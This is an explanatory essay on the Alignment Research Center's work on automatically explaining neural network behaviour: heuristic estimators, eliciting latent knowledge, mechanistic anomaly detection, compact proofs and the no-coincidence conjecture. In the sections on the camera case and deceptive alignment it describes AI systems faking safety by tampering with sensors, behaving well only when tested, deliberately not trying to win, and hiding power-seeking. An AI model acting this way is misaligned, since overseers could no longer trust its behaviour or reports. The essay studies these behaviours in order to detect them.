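# Can neural network behaviour be explained automatically, and what follows for AI alignment if it cannot?

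## Why an explanation of a network's behaviour is wanted

Research on automatic explanation in AI safety aims to find an algorithm that takes a trained neural network and works out why it behaves as it does. A behaviour here is a statistical regularity in the network's outputs over many inputs, such as how often it answers arithmetic questions correctly. An explanation is a description of the network's internal structure from which a person or another program could derive that regularity. It may be far too long for anyone to read. Some plans for keeping advanced AI systems under human control depend on machines producing many such explanations, and nobody yet knows whether machines can do this.

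### Training and testing a network

A neural network turns an input, such as an image or a passage of text, into a list of numbers, then multiplies and adds those numbers through many layers, with a simple nonlinear step between layers. The result is an output, such as a guess at the next word. The multipliers are the network's weights, also called parameters. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion of them.

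Developers set a network's weights by training rather than by hand. They first pick a loss, a number that measures how bad an output is. For a language model, the usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the word that came next, so the loss is close to zero for a confident correct guess and large for a confident wrong one. They then run gradient descent, in which a program works out whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower the loss on a batch of examples, shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers it, and repeats this a great many times. This produces a network that achieves a low loss, but it doesn't produce an explanation of why the network does so.

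The examples come from an input distribution, which specifies how likely each input is. It might cover text from the web, or the requests that users type into a chatbot. If D is the distribution, f the network and ℓ the loss, developers want to know the average of ℓ(f(x)) over inputs x drawn from D. There are far too many possible inputs to compute this average exactly, so developers estimate it by sampling, which means running the network on n random inputs from D and averaging the losses. The typical error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so running a hundred times as many tests makes it ten times smaller. Nearly all testing of AI systems takes this form because sampling requires no understanding of the network and works equally well on small and huge networks.

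### What sampling misses

Suppose a network fails on one input in ten million. A developer who runs 100,000 random tests has a (1 − 1/10,000,000)^100,000, or about 99%, chance of seeing no failure, so a clean result is hardly any evidence that the flaw is absent. The developer would need roughly 30 million tests to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

By the same calculation, 100,000 clean tests can show, with 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below about 3 in 100,000. A service that handles 100 million requests a day could still fail up to about 3,000 times daily. Whether this matters depends on the failure. A chatbot can be excellent even if it gets one recipe in ten million wrong, but nobody would accept an AI system that sabotages the computers it runs on at that rate. Low probability estimation is the task of estimating how likely such rare outputs are.

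More tests would help here, but they would take more resources. The calculation also assumes that the test inputs come from the same distribution as the inputs the network will receive in use. Those inputs shift as users and the world change, and a system that acts on the world alters its own future inputs. Where the two distributions differ, even a million tests without a failure give no statistical guarantee about the network's behaviour in use.

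### The camera case

Sometimes even a test on exactly the right input would not reveal the problem, because the output looks good and the problem is in how the network produced it. In *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021), Christiano, Cotra and Xu use a camera as their central example. They wrote it for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit whose stated mission is to align future machine learning systems with human interests. Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, founded ARC and announced in *Returning to ARC* (2026) that he had returned as executive director. He also sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, which controls OpenAI.

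Suppose developers train a network to predict what cameras and other sensors will record. A planning program uses the network to predict what the cameras would show after each of many possible sequences of actions, then picks the sequence whose predicted footage people like best. Suppose also that people like footage of a smiling human face. The network could predict such footage because a person will be standing there, in which case it computes how light reflects off their face, or because someone will tamper with the camera so that it shows a picture of a face. The predicted pixels can be identical. A good predictor must represent the tampering internally to compute its effect on the image, but the output need not show any sign of it. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting the model to report information that it represents internally but its output does not show.

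Training a network to answer the question "is the person really there?" and rewarding correct answers would not ensure that it tells the truth. Trainers can only reward answers they can check, and in those cases the truth is the same as what a well-informed human would believe. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* gives the example of a language model that earns the same reward for telling the truth as for telling the questioner what he already believes, so the training gives it no reason to do one rather than the other.

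Tampering may not stay rare, either. In a later essay for the Alignment Research Center, *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* (December 2022), Christiano argues that if keeping people safe gets harder over time, for example because hostile AI systems become more sophisticated, actions that fake safety should eventually become more common than actions that produce it. A planner that searches hard for good footage will then tend to choose actions that fake safety.

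An explanation of why the network predicts faces would help because the two cases have different causes inside the network. In what he calls a caricature, Christiano imagines a single neuron (one of the intermediate numbers in the arithmetic) that stands for "there is a person in front of the camera". Experiments confirm that turning it on leads to faces in the predicted footage, and that it tends to be on when one would expect a person to be there. Finding that neuron would be the hard part of explaining the faces, and it would also provide a check, because if the network predicts a face while the neuron is off, something other than a person is producing the face. Christiano does not expect real networks to contain anything this simple. The information may lie in a complicated function of many neurons, but he claims that explaining the faces and spotting the fakes would still both depend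 on finding it.

### Deceptive alignment

A network is deceptively aligned if it pursues a goal that its developers did not intend, and behaves well in training because doing so serves that goal. Gradient descent changes a network that scores badly, so a network that models this process and has a goal it would keep has a reason to score well until it judges that misbehaviour is safe. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano describes a system whose only goal is to be deployed as broadly as possible. It would do whatever made it look aligned in every evaluation, and training would reinforce it for doing so. By contrast, he describes present systems as fixed on the task at hand, though fully aware that developers are evaluating them, and he thinks it unclear whether more training of the current kind would make them robustly seek reward.

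Developers' tests have the same limitation as the camera in the earlier example. A network may behave well in a test because it behaves well generally, or only because it can tell that it is being tested, and the results don't show which. If the network can tell tests from real use, adding more tests doesn't help, because it can recognise those too.

In the Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), ARC researcher Mike Winer, speaking for himself and not for the organisation, argues that a low loss on a sample of 100 random inputs never justifies concluding that the average loss over all inputs is low. As plain statistics, this rule is too strong. If the inputs are drawn at random and the loss has an upper limit, a low average over enough samples is good evidence of a low overall average, even if the network is deceptive. The rule makes more sense for rare disasters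 and for inputs unlike the tested ones. Winer's reason for it is that, throughout training, gradient descent has optimised the weights to look good to people. He adds that inspecting neurons one at a time would not be enough, because deception, like any other kind of thinking, would lie in how the parts interact and not in any single neuron.

Some researchers doubt that alignment needs this kind of explanation. *No, alignment isn't solved*, a March 2026 article in Transformer, reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso left a safety job because he thought current strategies would be enough. It also quotes Jan Leike, who leads the Alignment Science team at the AI company Anthropic, on improving safeguards step by step along with the models. Christiano's own estimates partly support this view. He puts the chance that existing methods of alignment and control break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman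 at 20–30%, and ARC's chance of reaching its most ambitious goals in time at about 10%. He calls the work a backup plan. The case for it is that little else would be available if the other methods did break down.

### The three-step plan

ARC's plan in December 2022 was aimed at ELK and, in Christiano's words, "maybe also deceptive alignment". It had three steps:

1. Formalise what an explanation is, so that a program can check one. ARC's candidate was the heuristic argument, a kind of derivation weaker than a proof.
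2. Find explanations for important behaviours of a model. They have to be specific enough to separate a real face from a faked one.
3. Given a new instance of a behaviour, decide whether it happened "because of" the explanation already found.

In the camera example, developers would collect situations in which they are sure the cameras worked, and an algorithm would find an explanation of why the network predicts faces in those situations. Later, the planner would propose an action after which the network again predicts a face. The plan would go ahead if the earlier explanation also accounted for this prediction; otherwise, the system would raise a flag. This procedure is called mechanistic anomaly detection.

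Christiano thought all three steps were very difficult. He had some intuition about why formalising explanations and applying them to new instances should be possible, and he expected significant progress on these within six months. He had "no simple intuitive story" for finding explanations, so he called that step the natural candidate for the main technical risk. Gradient descent finds weights that work, but there is no guarantee that a comparable search will find the reason they work, which might be much harder to find than the weights. He still planned to put only about 30% of ARC's research into finding explanations, because he thought the question would be easier to attack once someone had properly defined an explanation.

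His confidence about the third step now looks premature. In 2026 Winer wrote that nobody had managed to turn mechanistic anomaly detection into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and that ARC had mostly set it aside. ARC hoped instead to use explanations to estimate from a model's weights how often it would do something catastrophic, without first having to see it happen, and then to train the model until the estimate was acceptably small.

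### Existence, cost and use

Three questions run through all of this, and the answer to one does not settle the others.

- Does an explanation exist? A network might show some regularity by sheer accident of its arithmetic, with nothing to be said about it except that it happens.
- Can anyone find the explanation affordably? A 600-digit number may be divisible because it is the product of two large primes. The two primes are a complete explanation and a computer can check them in an instant, but nobody knows a practical way to find them on an ordinary computer.
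- What is the explanation good for? It might account correctly for a network's average behaviour and still be too coarse to tell a real face from a faked one.

In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano says he thinks it very likely that all computational phenomena have good explanations. He puts the odds that finding these explanations is not much harder than finding the phenomena themselves at "less than 50-50". He is convinced that success on both counts would transform alignment, though he grants that this should not seem obvious to others.

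How much computation a problem requires is a question for computational complexity theory, which studies how the work grows with the problem's size. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps never exceeds a constant multiple of some fixed power of the input's length, n. Theorists use polynomial time as a rough standard for what is practical to compute. For an input of length 100, an algorithm that takes n^3 steps needs a million, which a computer finishes almost instantly. Trying every string of 100 bits takes 2^100 steps, about 10^30, which is far too many to be practical.

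NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a short certificate that a program can check in polynomial time. "Is there an input of at most 1,000 words on which this network gives the forbidden output?" is in NP because the input itself is the certificate. coNP is the class in which every "no" has such a certificate. "Is the network safe on all inputs of at most 1,000 words?" is in coNP because one bad input refutes it, but nobody knows a general way to give a short proof that no bad input exists. Safety assurances tend to take this second form. Most complexity theorists believe that some NP problems have no polynomial-time algorithm and that some true statements of the coNP kind have no short proofs, but no one has proved either. If a program can check a short explanation quickly, then searching for one is an NP problem, but quick checking doesn't determine how hard the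 search is.

Results of this sort usually concern the worst case. They are claims about every instance of a problem, so one family of hard instances is enough to make the problem count as hard. An average-case claim is about typical instances drawn from a stated distribution. A problem can be intractable in the worst case but easy on nearly every instance that arises in practice. ARC chooses to work with the worst case, and is unsatisfied with an algorithm if its researchers can see any plausible way for it to eventually break down. This lets them reject most ideas on paper without building them. ARC admits that the method may completely miss strategies that exploit the structure of realistic networks.

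## What counts as an explanation

To search for explanations automatically, a program needs a test for what counts as one. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) had no such test when it drew up its plan, and it acknowledges in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* that it does not yet have an adequate notion of explanation. ARC does not expect to prove the regularities it cares about, but hopes to explain them in some weaker sense. It names two candidates for that sense, the heuristic argument and causal scrubbing, which is a method from the AI safety group Redwood Research for testing hypotheses about what happens inside a network.

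### Four kinds of support for a claim

Suppose developers claim that a network gives a forbidden output on fewer than one input in a million. They could support the claim with a formal proof, a sample average, a human-readable account or a heuristic argument.

A program can check each step of a formal proof, and no later discovery can overturn the result. But a proof has to rule out every way the claim could fail, which can make it too long to be practical. If the set of inputs is finite, running the network on all of them is always one possible proof, but there are usually far too many inputs.

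Developers can choose how many runs to include in a sample average, and they can easily calculate its likely error. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) acknowledge that such an average can be better evidence than a heuristic argument. They consider a Boolean circuit, a fixed network of logic gates that maps bits to bits. If it outputs 1 on each of 1,000 random inputs, they find this more convincing than a heuristic argument for the same conclusion, because no overlooked consideration could overturn it. But they object that the samples don't show why the circuit outputs 1. Sampling would give the same result if someone had obfuscated the circuit, that is, rewritten it so that efficient inspection reveals only its inputs and outputs, whereas a short proof that the output is always 1 has to reveal some of the circuit's structure.

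A human-readable account is a description such as "the network looks for the largest number and copies it". The description guarantees nothing by itself, so researchers test it with experiments, for example by removing the parts of the network that it leaves out and checking whether the behaviour stays the same. Producing such an account takes skilled labour, and the account usually covers only part of what a network does.

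A heuristic argument is a derivation that may assume quantities are independent until someone points out a connection. It gives a best guess with no guaranteed limit on the error, and a later argument can overturn it. But it is usually much easier to find than a proof, and it can take much less computation than sampling when the event is rare. Distinguishing a probability of 2^-256 from one of 2^-512 would take about 2^256 samples, but for many Boolean circuits a heuristic argument can do it with exponentially less work.

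### The presumption of independence

Two events are independent if the chance that both happen is the product of their separate chances. In a complicated computation, people usually can't work out how two intermediate results are related. The presumption of independence is the rule of multiplying the chances anyway and revising the answer if someone finds a connection.

Mathematicians have long reasoned this way about prime numbers. Twin primes are pairs of primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13, and nobody has proved that there are infinitely many such pairs. A random number below N is prime with probability about 1/ln N. If "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" were independent, both would hold with probability about 1/ln²N, which gives about N/ln²N pairs below N. This count grows without limit as N increases, so by this argument there should be infinitely many pairs.

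The two events are connected, though. If x is a prime above 2, then x + 2 is odd, which doubles its chance of being prime. Divisibility by 3 lowers the estimate. Two thirds of all numbers are not multiples of 3, but when x is not a multiple of 3, the same is true of x + 2 only half the time, which multiplies the estimate by 3/4. Each larger prime contributes a factor closer to 1. Together, the known corrections raise the estimate by about 30%. Brent (2014), in *Twin primes (seem to be) more random than primes*, reports computational evidence that a random model with such corrections fits the twin primes even better than the corresponding model fits the primes themselves.

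An estimate of this kind can be wrong by chance. For example, the uncorrected argument predicts about one twin prime pair between 10,000 and 10,100, but there are four. An estimate can also be wrong because someone has missed a connection, and then the error can be arbitrarily large. The same reasoning predicts, with probability 1, that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by one. But one number in each such pair must be even, and 2 is the only even prime, so the only such pair is 2 and 3.

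Some connections are much harder to spot. For the equation a³ + b³ = c³ in positive whole numbers, Christiano and colleagues show that the heuristic predicts solutions with probability 1, with about three of them expected up to a million. A search up to a million finds none, which should happen about 5% of the time. The reason is an algebraic identity that turns any solution into a larger one. With more work, mathematicians can show that every large solution must come from a smaller one in this way, so if there are no small solutions there are none at all, and the probability falls from 1 to 0. For a⁴ + b⁴ + c⁴ = d⁴, however, the heuristic correctly predicts solutions. Euler conjectured that there were none, but a counterexample was found in 1988.

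The same method applies to a Boolean circuit, which is more like a neural network. The following circuit reproduces the numbers from a three-input example by Christiano and colleagues. The inputs z1, z2 and z3 are each 0 or 1 with equal probability.

- Gate s outputs 1 if exactly one of z1 and z3 is 1.
- Gate a outputs 1 if s is 1 and at least one of z1 and z2 is 1.
- Gate b outputs 1 if s is 1 and at least one of z2 and z3 is 1.
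- The final output is 1 if exactly one of a and b is 1.

If every gate's inputs were independent, s would be 1 half the time and each "at least one" condition would hold three quarters of the time. Gates a and b would then each be 1 with probability 3/8, and the output would be 1 with probability 2 × 3/8 × 5/8 = 30/64, or about 47%. The true probability is 25%, because two of the eight possible inputs produce a 1.

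Now suppose someone points out that a and b share the input s. The output can only be 1 when s is 1, which happens half the time. In those cases a and b are each 1 with probability 3/4, so presuming they are otherwise independent gives 1/2 × 2 × 3/4 × 1/4 = 3/16, or about 19%. This is much closer, but too low. The error disappears if we also notice that when s is 1, either z1 or z3 is 1. At least one of a and b must then be 1, and they differ exactly when z2 is 0. The estimate becomes 1/2 × 1/2, which is the true 25%.

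### An estimator that takes advice

In this example, a person supplied the observations and did the arithmetic. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants a program that can do the arithmetic for any observations it receives. ARC's *Research update* describes such a program, a heuristic estimator, as forming a "subjective expected value" of a quantity from arguments. ARC writes this value as G(X | π), where X is the quantity and π, the advice, is the string containing the explanation. In the example, X is how often the final output is 1, and π is first empty, then "a and b share the input s", and so on.

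A proof checker also takes a claim and a string, but it outputs "true", "false" or "not a valid proof", so without a valid proof, its output doesn't show whether the claim is true. An estimator always outputs a number, even if the string π is empty. It must also combine several arguments, since none of them is conclusive.

Christiano and colleagues list six properties that a good estimator should have. It should estimate a constant as itself, estimate a sum as the sum of the separate estimates, and respect proofs. Its estimate should not change when irrelevant arguments are added, or when relevant ones are repeated or reordered. It should also presume that two quantities are independent when no argument connects them. Christiano and colleagues knew of no estimator with all six properties.

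The list is harder to satisfy than it looks. For example, an estimator that returns the midpoint between the best proven upper and lower limits on a quantity breaks the rule about sums. Let A and B each be 0 or 1, with definitions so complicated that nobody can prove anything else about them. Exactly one of the products AB, A(1−B), (1−A)B and (1−A)(1−B) equals 1, so their sum is provably 1, and the estimator returns 1 for it. But it returns 1/2 for each product, and these four estimates add up to 2. A more serious attempt, which tracks whatever correlations π specifies, often produces "probabilities" below 0 or above 1.

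A valid argument can sometimes make even a perfect estimator's estimate less accurate. Suppose A, B and C are each +1 or −1, and the estimate of their sum is 0. A proof that A is +1 should raise the estimate to 1. But if B and C are both −1, the true sum is −1, so the proof moves the estimate further from the true sum. Christiano and colleagues expect that someone who searches for misleading arguments can usually find them. This matters for alignment because a deceptive AI system could give an explanation that is valid at every step and still misleading.

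By 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) had added a computing budget, m, to its estimator, which Christiano now writes as G_m(X | π). He notes in *Returning to ARC* that the quality of the estimate depends on how much computation one is willing to use. The budget lets ARC divide the work between the advice, π, and the estimator. *Competing with sampling* (ARC, 2025) illustrates this with a Boolean circuit that has 100 input bits and outputs 1 about 49% of the time, where a naive argument predicts 50%. Perhaps only the first 10 bits affect the output, and it happens by chance to be 1 on 49% of their 1,024 combinations. The advice should then include the fact that the other 90 bits do not matter, but leave out the 49%, which has no deeper reason. The estimator computes that figure by checking the 1,024 combinations, and if its budget covers only 512 of them, it treats the rest as evenly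 split.

Advice could also state the answer without explaining it. If X is a network's average output, π could be that number, and the estimator could copy it. To prevent this, ARC requires one explanation to work for many questions. The network takes an extra input c, which serves as the question, and the estimator must be accurate on average over random choices of c, using the same π throughout. ARC builds this requirement into its matching sampling principle, the conjecture that with suitable advice such an estimator can always do at least as well as sampling with the same amount of computation. For a network with a trillion parameters, Christiano hopes for a single explanation with roughly a trillion parameters. A very specific question might need some extra advice, about as long as the question.

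### The meaning of "mechanistic"

Under the definition so far, sampling would count as a heuristic estimator. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge this and exclude sampling by asking for estimators that deduce an answer from structure. ARC now calls such estimators mechanistic.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) explains the idea with a network that takes n bits as input. There is a simple argument that the network's average output is 0, but nothing else is known about its structure. An estimator then runs the network on 100 inputs and gets 1 every time. A statistician would conclude that the average is close to 1. A mechanistic estimator should answer 100/2^n, because it has established the output on only 100 of the 2^n inputs and has found no structural reason to expect the same output on the others. With n = 100, its answer is about 8 × 10^-29. If the network does output 1 on every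 input, this estimate is too low by almost 1. ARC accepts that error because it believes that a short explanation of the constant output would then exist, and the estimator may answer 1 only when it receives that explanation.

In the other example, from Mike Winer's account of the Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) work, the cautious answer is the better one. The Liouville function λ(i) is +1 if i has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. The task is to estimate its average over the numbers up to 2^30, about a billion. A sampler adds up the λ values of m of these numbers and divides by m. The mechanistic estimator starts from the presumption that +1 and −1 are equally common and that different values of λ are unrelated. It can use the same m values, but it divides their sum by 2^30, because under that presumption the remaining values are still expected to average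 zero. If 520 of 1,000 values are +1, the sampler's estimate is 0.04 and the mechanistic estimate is about 0.00000004. Mathematicians have proved that the average tends to zero, so the sampler's 0.04 is mostly noise. Nobody has proved that the values are unrelated. ARC's position is that if they turned out to be related, some further argument would account for the connection and correct the estimate.

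A program that samples at points that look random but come from a fixed rule explains no more than ordinary sampling does, so randomness does not separate the two approaches. In 2025 ARC still offered "avoids random or pseudorandom sampling" as a rough test for a mechanistic method, while warning that it was not entirely correct. Winer's 2026 version allows an estimator to pick inputs at random and forbids only the inference that unexamined cases resemble examined ones. He extends the ban on this inference to every component of the network and to any complicated object computed from it.

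Winer also says that ARC has no clear definition of "mechanistic". ARC's researchers have strong shared opinions about which methods qualify, and these are enough to guide their own work. The lack of a definition is a weakness for outsiders, because "a mechanistic estimator exists for every network" is not yet a mathematical statement that anyone could prove or refute. A critic who produced a counterexample could be told that his method was not mechanistic in the right way. The accuracy and compute use of a particular estimator can still be measured. If a program predicted rare failures from the weights far better than sampling could, developers would want to use it whether or not it counted as mechanistic.

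### What an explanation of a chess program would do

In the discussion under *Returning to ARC*, a reader asked Christiano what a successful explanation of a chess program would look like, given that nobody could read the explanation. He described the questions that a program could answer by using it.

One quantity to estimate is how often a chess-playing neural network beats a given opponent from a given position. The estimator should calculate this from the rules of chess and the network's weights, using less computation than it would take to reach the same accuracy by playing games. It would also need an explanation of the opponent, which gradient descent would have to find if the opponent were a neural network, and a person would have to write if it were a hand-written program. Christiano conjectures that writing the explanation is not much harder than designing the program was.

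Another use of an explanation is to find positions where the program plays badly. Its good play depends on certain assumptions about the positions it meets. An explanation should identify these assumptions, and we could then search for positions that violate them.

The most important case for safety is a program that could win but does not try. According to Christiano, the word "trying" would never appear in the estimator's output. The estimator would give a lower chance of winning in those games, because trying raises the chance of victory through some mechanism in the network, and an explanation of the wins has to include that mechanism. He treats an attempt to seize power the same way. Developers would ask how likely it is that something would look horribly wrong if they investigated an incident, and the estimate should jump when the attempt begins. Christiano acknowledges that this fails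 if the system could hide the attempt even from the investigation.

Such an explanation would be a fast substitute for tests that are too slow, too rare or too dangerous to run. It would not teach anyone chess, and a person could extract the rules from it only by asking a precise question whose answer was the rules. Christiano expects explaining a chess network to be about as hard as explaining a language model, except that the language model's inputs are less well defined.

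### Compact proofs

A stricter approach keeps formal proof as the standard and uses an understanding of the network to shorten the proof. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried this, with funding from ARC, in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained 151 very small transformers, simplified versions of the networks behind modern language models, to pick the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. On average, the networks were right on 99.92% of sequences.

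The researchers studied one network closely and then confirmed with measurements that the others worked the same way. A transformer's attention mechanism assigns each number in the sequence a weight and passes on the weighted mixture. In these networks, raising a number by one multiplies its weight by about 3.4, so the largest number usually makes up most of the mixture. The network then copies that number to the output.

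The team built 102 proof strategies that use different amounts of this account, and each computes a guaranteed minimum accuracy for the network. Three of them show the range, with figures averaged over the 151 networks.

| Method of proof | Accuracy it guarantees | Arithmetic operations |
|---|---|---|
| Run all 16.8 million sequences | 99.92% | about 140 trillion |
| Check sequences with at most three different numbers | 95.31% | about 34 million |
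| Use the full account of the mechanism | 70.2% | about 2 million |

The 34-million-step proof relies on the fact that if one of these transformers is right on certain simple sequences, it must also be right on the more complicated sequences built from the same numbers. The two-million-step proof also relies on small numbers getting little weight, and it assumes that each of them does as much damage as the worst of them could. Without one technical trick, the accuracy this proof guarantees falls from 70.2% to 34.9%, and some other short proofs guarantee almost nothing. These drops are only in provable accuracy, since the networks are equally accurate in every row of the table.

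Gross and colleagues also found that proofs of the same length tended to give tighter guarantees for networks that more closely matched the simplified account. The correlation was loose, but it suggests that such proofs can be used to grade explanations. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), which draws on this work and on follow-up papers from 2024 and 2025, recommends them for that purpose. A verifier takes the network's weights and an explanation from any source, and returns a guaranteed level of performance. The tightness of the guarantee measures the explanation's accuracy, and the shortness of the proof measures its simplicity.

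The main obstacle was noise. One part of the account replaces a product of several matrices (tables of weights) with a single dominant pattern, about 620 times as strong as the next one, and what remains is small and has no visible structure. But when Gross and colleagues simplified each matrix separately to save computation, they had to assume, for the proof to be valid, that the small leftovers combined in the worst possible way. The resulting error limit was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless. They suspect that there is often no short, readable reason why such errors fail to build up. They suggest replacing the worst-case assumption with a heuristic one. The presumption of independence would help here, because unrelated errors mostly cancel.

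These networks have one layer and lack components that ordinary language models contain. The brute-force proof was feasible only for sequences of up to four numbers. Since worst-case noise can grow quickly from one component to the next, proofs about large networks look much less promising than these figures alone suggest.

### Is a readable explanation harder to find?

In his December 2022 essay for the Alignment Research Center, Christiano argued that finding explanations is a relatively unambitious goal for interpretability, the study of what goes on inside networks. Researchers in that field usually want an explanation that is short or that people can understand, and he thought this was probably "a significantly higher bar" than finding any explanation at all.

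Human-readable explanations and the explanations ARC wants have to meet different standards. A human-readable explanation may be partial and informal, and it succeeds if it improves someone's understanding. ARC's may be enormous, but an estimator must be able to derive accurate numbers from it. If the standards were the same, Christiano would be right that his goal is the less ambitious one, because any human-readable explanation would also meet it. But he wrote in the same essay that an intuitively valid explanation might not be a formally valid heuristic argument, in which case his goal could turn out to be the more ambitious one.

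The small transformers show how much work can remain after people feel that they understand a network. "Attend to the largest number and copy it" is a readable and essentially correct account of what they do, yet the full proof built on it guarantees only 70.2% accuracy for networks that achieve 99.92%. A heuristic argument would not have to assume the worst about noise, so its estimate should be closer to the true accuracy. The gap is therefore better evidence against proofs than against ARC's approach.

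ARC has also raised its own standard since 2022, when Christiano was tentatively optimistic that the likely forms of interpretability would be enough for ARC's plans. In the discussion below *Returning to ARC*, he asks for an exhaustive, fine-grained understanding of everything a network has learned. He says that ARC cannot yet achieve this even for the simplest networks, and doubts that any existing interpretability method can. Explanations are easier to find if they don't have to be readable, but requiring them to be complete may well add more difficulty than this removes.

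Others doubt that anyone can formalise heuristic arguments at all. David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, points out that mathematicians have long used such arguments, but no one has created a formal language for them as logicians did for proofs. He thinks doing so would be a revolutionary achievement in mathematics, and that ARC had made little progress on it before turning to questions closer to neural networks. Another critic, in *steelmanning heuristic arguments*, objects that ARC is trying to merge two unrelated things, statistical arguments from independence and chains of logical deduction.

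The three-input Boolean circuit counts against this second objection, at least in its strong form. The logical deduction "when s is 1, either z1 or z3 is 1" combined easily with estimates that presumed independence. But a person chose which presumption to drop at each step, and finding a general rule for that choice is an unsolved problem. Christiano and colleagues think that extending the presumption of independence coherently, for instance from facts about pairs of quantities to a guess about three at once, is probably the largest difficulty that arises in formalising heuristic arguments but not in formalising proofs.

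Matolcsi's objection is harder to answer, though ARC may not need a language for all of mathematics. Its current conjecture allows a different estimator for each network architecture, which is much easier to achieve than a single estimator for number theory, billiard balls and language models. ARC can therefore make progress on particular kinds of network without having the general theory.

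## Whether every surprising behaviour has an explanation

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) believes that explanations of network behaviour exist because it believes that anything in mathematics that looks like an outrageous coincidence has a reason behind it. The Fields medallist Timothy Gowers calls this the no-coincidence principle in *What Makes Mathematicians Believe Unproved Mathematical Statements?* (2023). He offers no proof, relying instead on long experience of apparent coincidences that turned out to have reasons.

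### Coincidences in mathematics

Mathematicians believe that π is a normal number, which means that every digit and every longer string of digits appears in its decimal expansion as often as in a random sequence. Nobody has proved this, or even ruled out that every digit is 0 or 1 from some point on. Gowers believes π is normal because he thinks any bias would need a reason, and almost every reason he can imagine would make the bias clear within the first million digits. By the time he wrote, computers had calculated 62.8 trillion digits, with no sign of a pattern.

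Suppose instead that 11% of the first million digits were 3s. Random digits would contain about 100,000 of them, with a standard deviation of 300. A count of 110,000 would be 33 standard deviations above that, and no mathematician would attribute it to chance.

Some real coincidences are nearly as striking. The number e^(π√163) is 262537412640768743.99999999999925..., which is within a trillionth of a whole number. Gowers explains that it is the sum of a series whose first two terms, 640320³ and 744, are whole numbers and whose later terms are all tiny.

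A pattern can have an explanation that falls short of a proof. The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025) gives the example of Chebyshev's bias. Odd primes leave a remainder of either 1 or 3 when divided by 4, and those with remainder 3 tend to be ahead, though one might expect an even split. Up to 100, there are 13 primes with remainder 3 and 11 with remainder 1. The usual heuristic explanation is that the even split applies to primes and their powers taken together. The square of every odd prime leaves remainder 1, so the squares fill part of the remainder-1 share and leave less of it for the primes. Mathematicians can turn this into a proof only by assuming strong forms of the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved conjecture about how the primes are spread out.

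Gowers restricts his principle to sufficiently natural statements, since anyone who looks through enough arbitrary statements will find coincidences that have no reason. A neural network with billions of parameters is hardly a natural mathematical object, so ARC's researchers instead count how many statements could have been chosen. For example, there are 1,024 statements that take 10 bits to specify. If each has a 1% chance of being true by luck, about ten will be true, and they need no explanation. A coincidence needs an explanation only if its probability is far below 1 in 2^k, where k is the number of bits it takes to specify the statement.

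### The computational no-coincidence conjecture

In 2023, ARC formulated a precise version of the principle for reversible Boolean circuits, which it published in 2025. A gate is reversible if different inputs always give different outputs. A circuit made of such gates shuffles the possible strings of bits, so each string is the output for exactly one input.

Let C be a reversible circuit that maps 3n bits to 3n bits. It has property P if no input that ends in n zeros gives an output that also ends in n zeros. ARC conjectures that there is a polynomial-time program V, the verifier, which receives C and an advice string π and meets two conditions:

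- For every C that has property P, there is a π, of length polynomial in the size of C, for which V outputs 1.
- For 99% of random reversible circuits C, there is no such π.

ARC suggests generating a random circuit with n² layers of n gates each. Every gate has three input bits and three output bits, and is equally likely to be any of the 40,320 reversible gates of that size. The wires into each layer are assigned at random.

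Property P is very unlikely to hold by chance. When n = 10, C shuffles strings of 30 bits. An input that ends in ten zeros has 20 other bits, so there are 2^20, or 1,048,576, such inputs. If C were a random shuffle, each of their outputs would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of ending in ten zeros. We would expect about 1,024 of them to do so, but property P requires that none does. If we treat the inputs as independent, which is nearly right, the chance of this is (1 − 1/1,024)^1,048,576, or about 10^-445. For general n, there are 2^(2n) such inputs, each with a chance of 2^-n, so the probability is (1 − 2^-n)^(2^(2n)), or roughly e^(-2^n).

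As n grows, this probability falls much faster than the number of circuits rises. For n = 20, there are about 10^56,000 circuits with the layout above, and each has a probability of about 10^-455,000 of having property P by chance, so we should not expect even one to have it by chance. For n = 10, there are about 10^6,400 circuits and a great many should have P by chance, but a computer can check any one of them by running all million inputs.

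Some circuits do have property P, however. A simple one uses 3n separate NOT gates to flip every bit, so an input that ends in zeros gives an output that ends in ones. This structure explains why the circuit has the property. ARC proposes that every circuit with property P has some structure that accounts for it, and that a fairly short string can describe this structure in a form a program can use.

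### Versions that failed

ARC first tried the principle on triangles in graphs. The example has three groups of 10,000 points each, and each pair of points from different groups is joined with probability 1/100. This gives about three million lines and about a million triangles, with a standard deviation of about 2,000. Ten million triangles would be an outrageous coincidence, but there would always be a short explanation. Some point in the first group must then belong to at least 1,000 triangles, whereas a point would normally belong to about 100. The advice can name that point, and the verifier can count its triangles without counting all the others.

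ARC proved a general version of this for large graphs, with a verifier that has only enough time to read the list of lines, not to count the triangles directly. Dmitry Vaintrob and Aryan Bhatt extended the result to polygons and to permanents, which are sums of products of a matrix's entries and are very hard to compute. ARC concluded that these settings were not rich enough to test the principle, and moved on to circuits.

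Its first conjecture about circuits considered circuits with n input bits and one output bit, and the coincidence was that the circuit always outputs 1. The conjecture failed for two reasons. Under some of the most natural ways of generating random circuits, most deep circuits give the same output on every input, so a constant output of 1 is not surprising. The verifier could also run the circuit on a few random inputs and accept if it got 1 every time, without using any advice.

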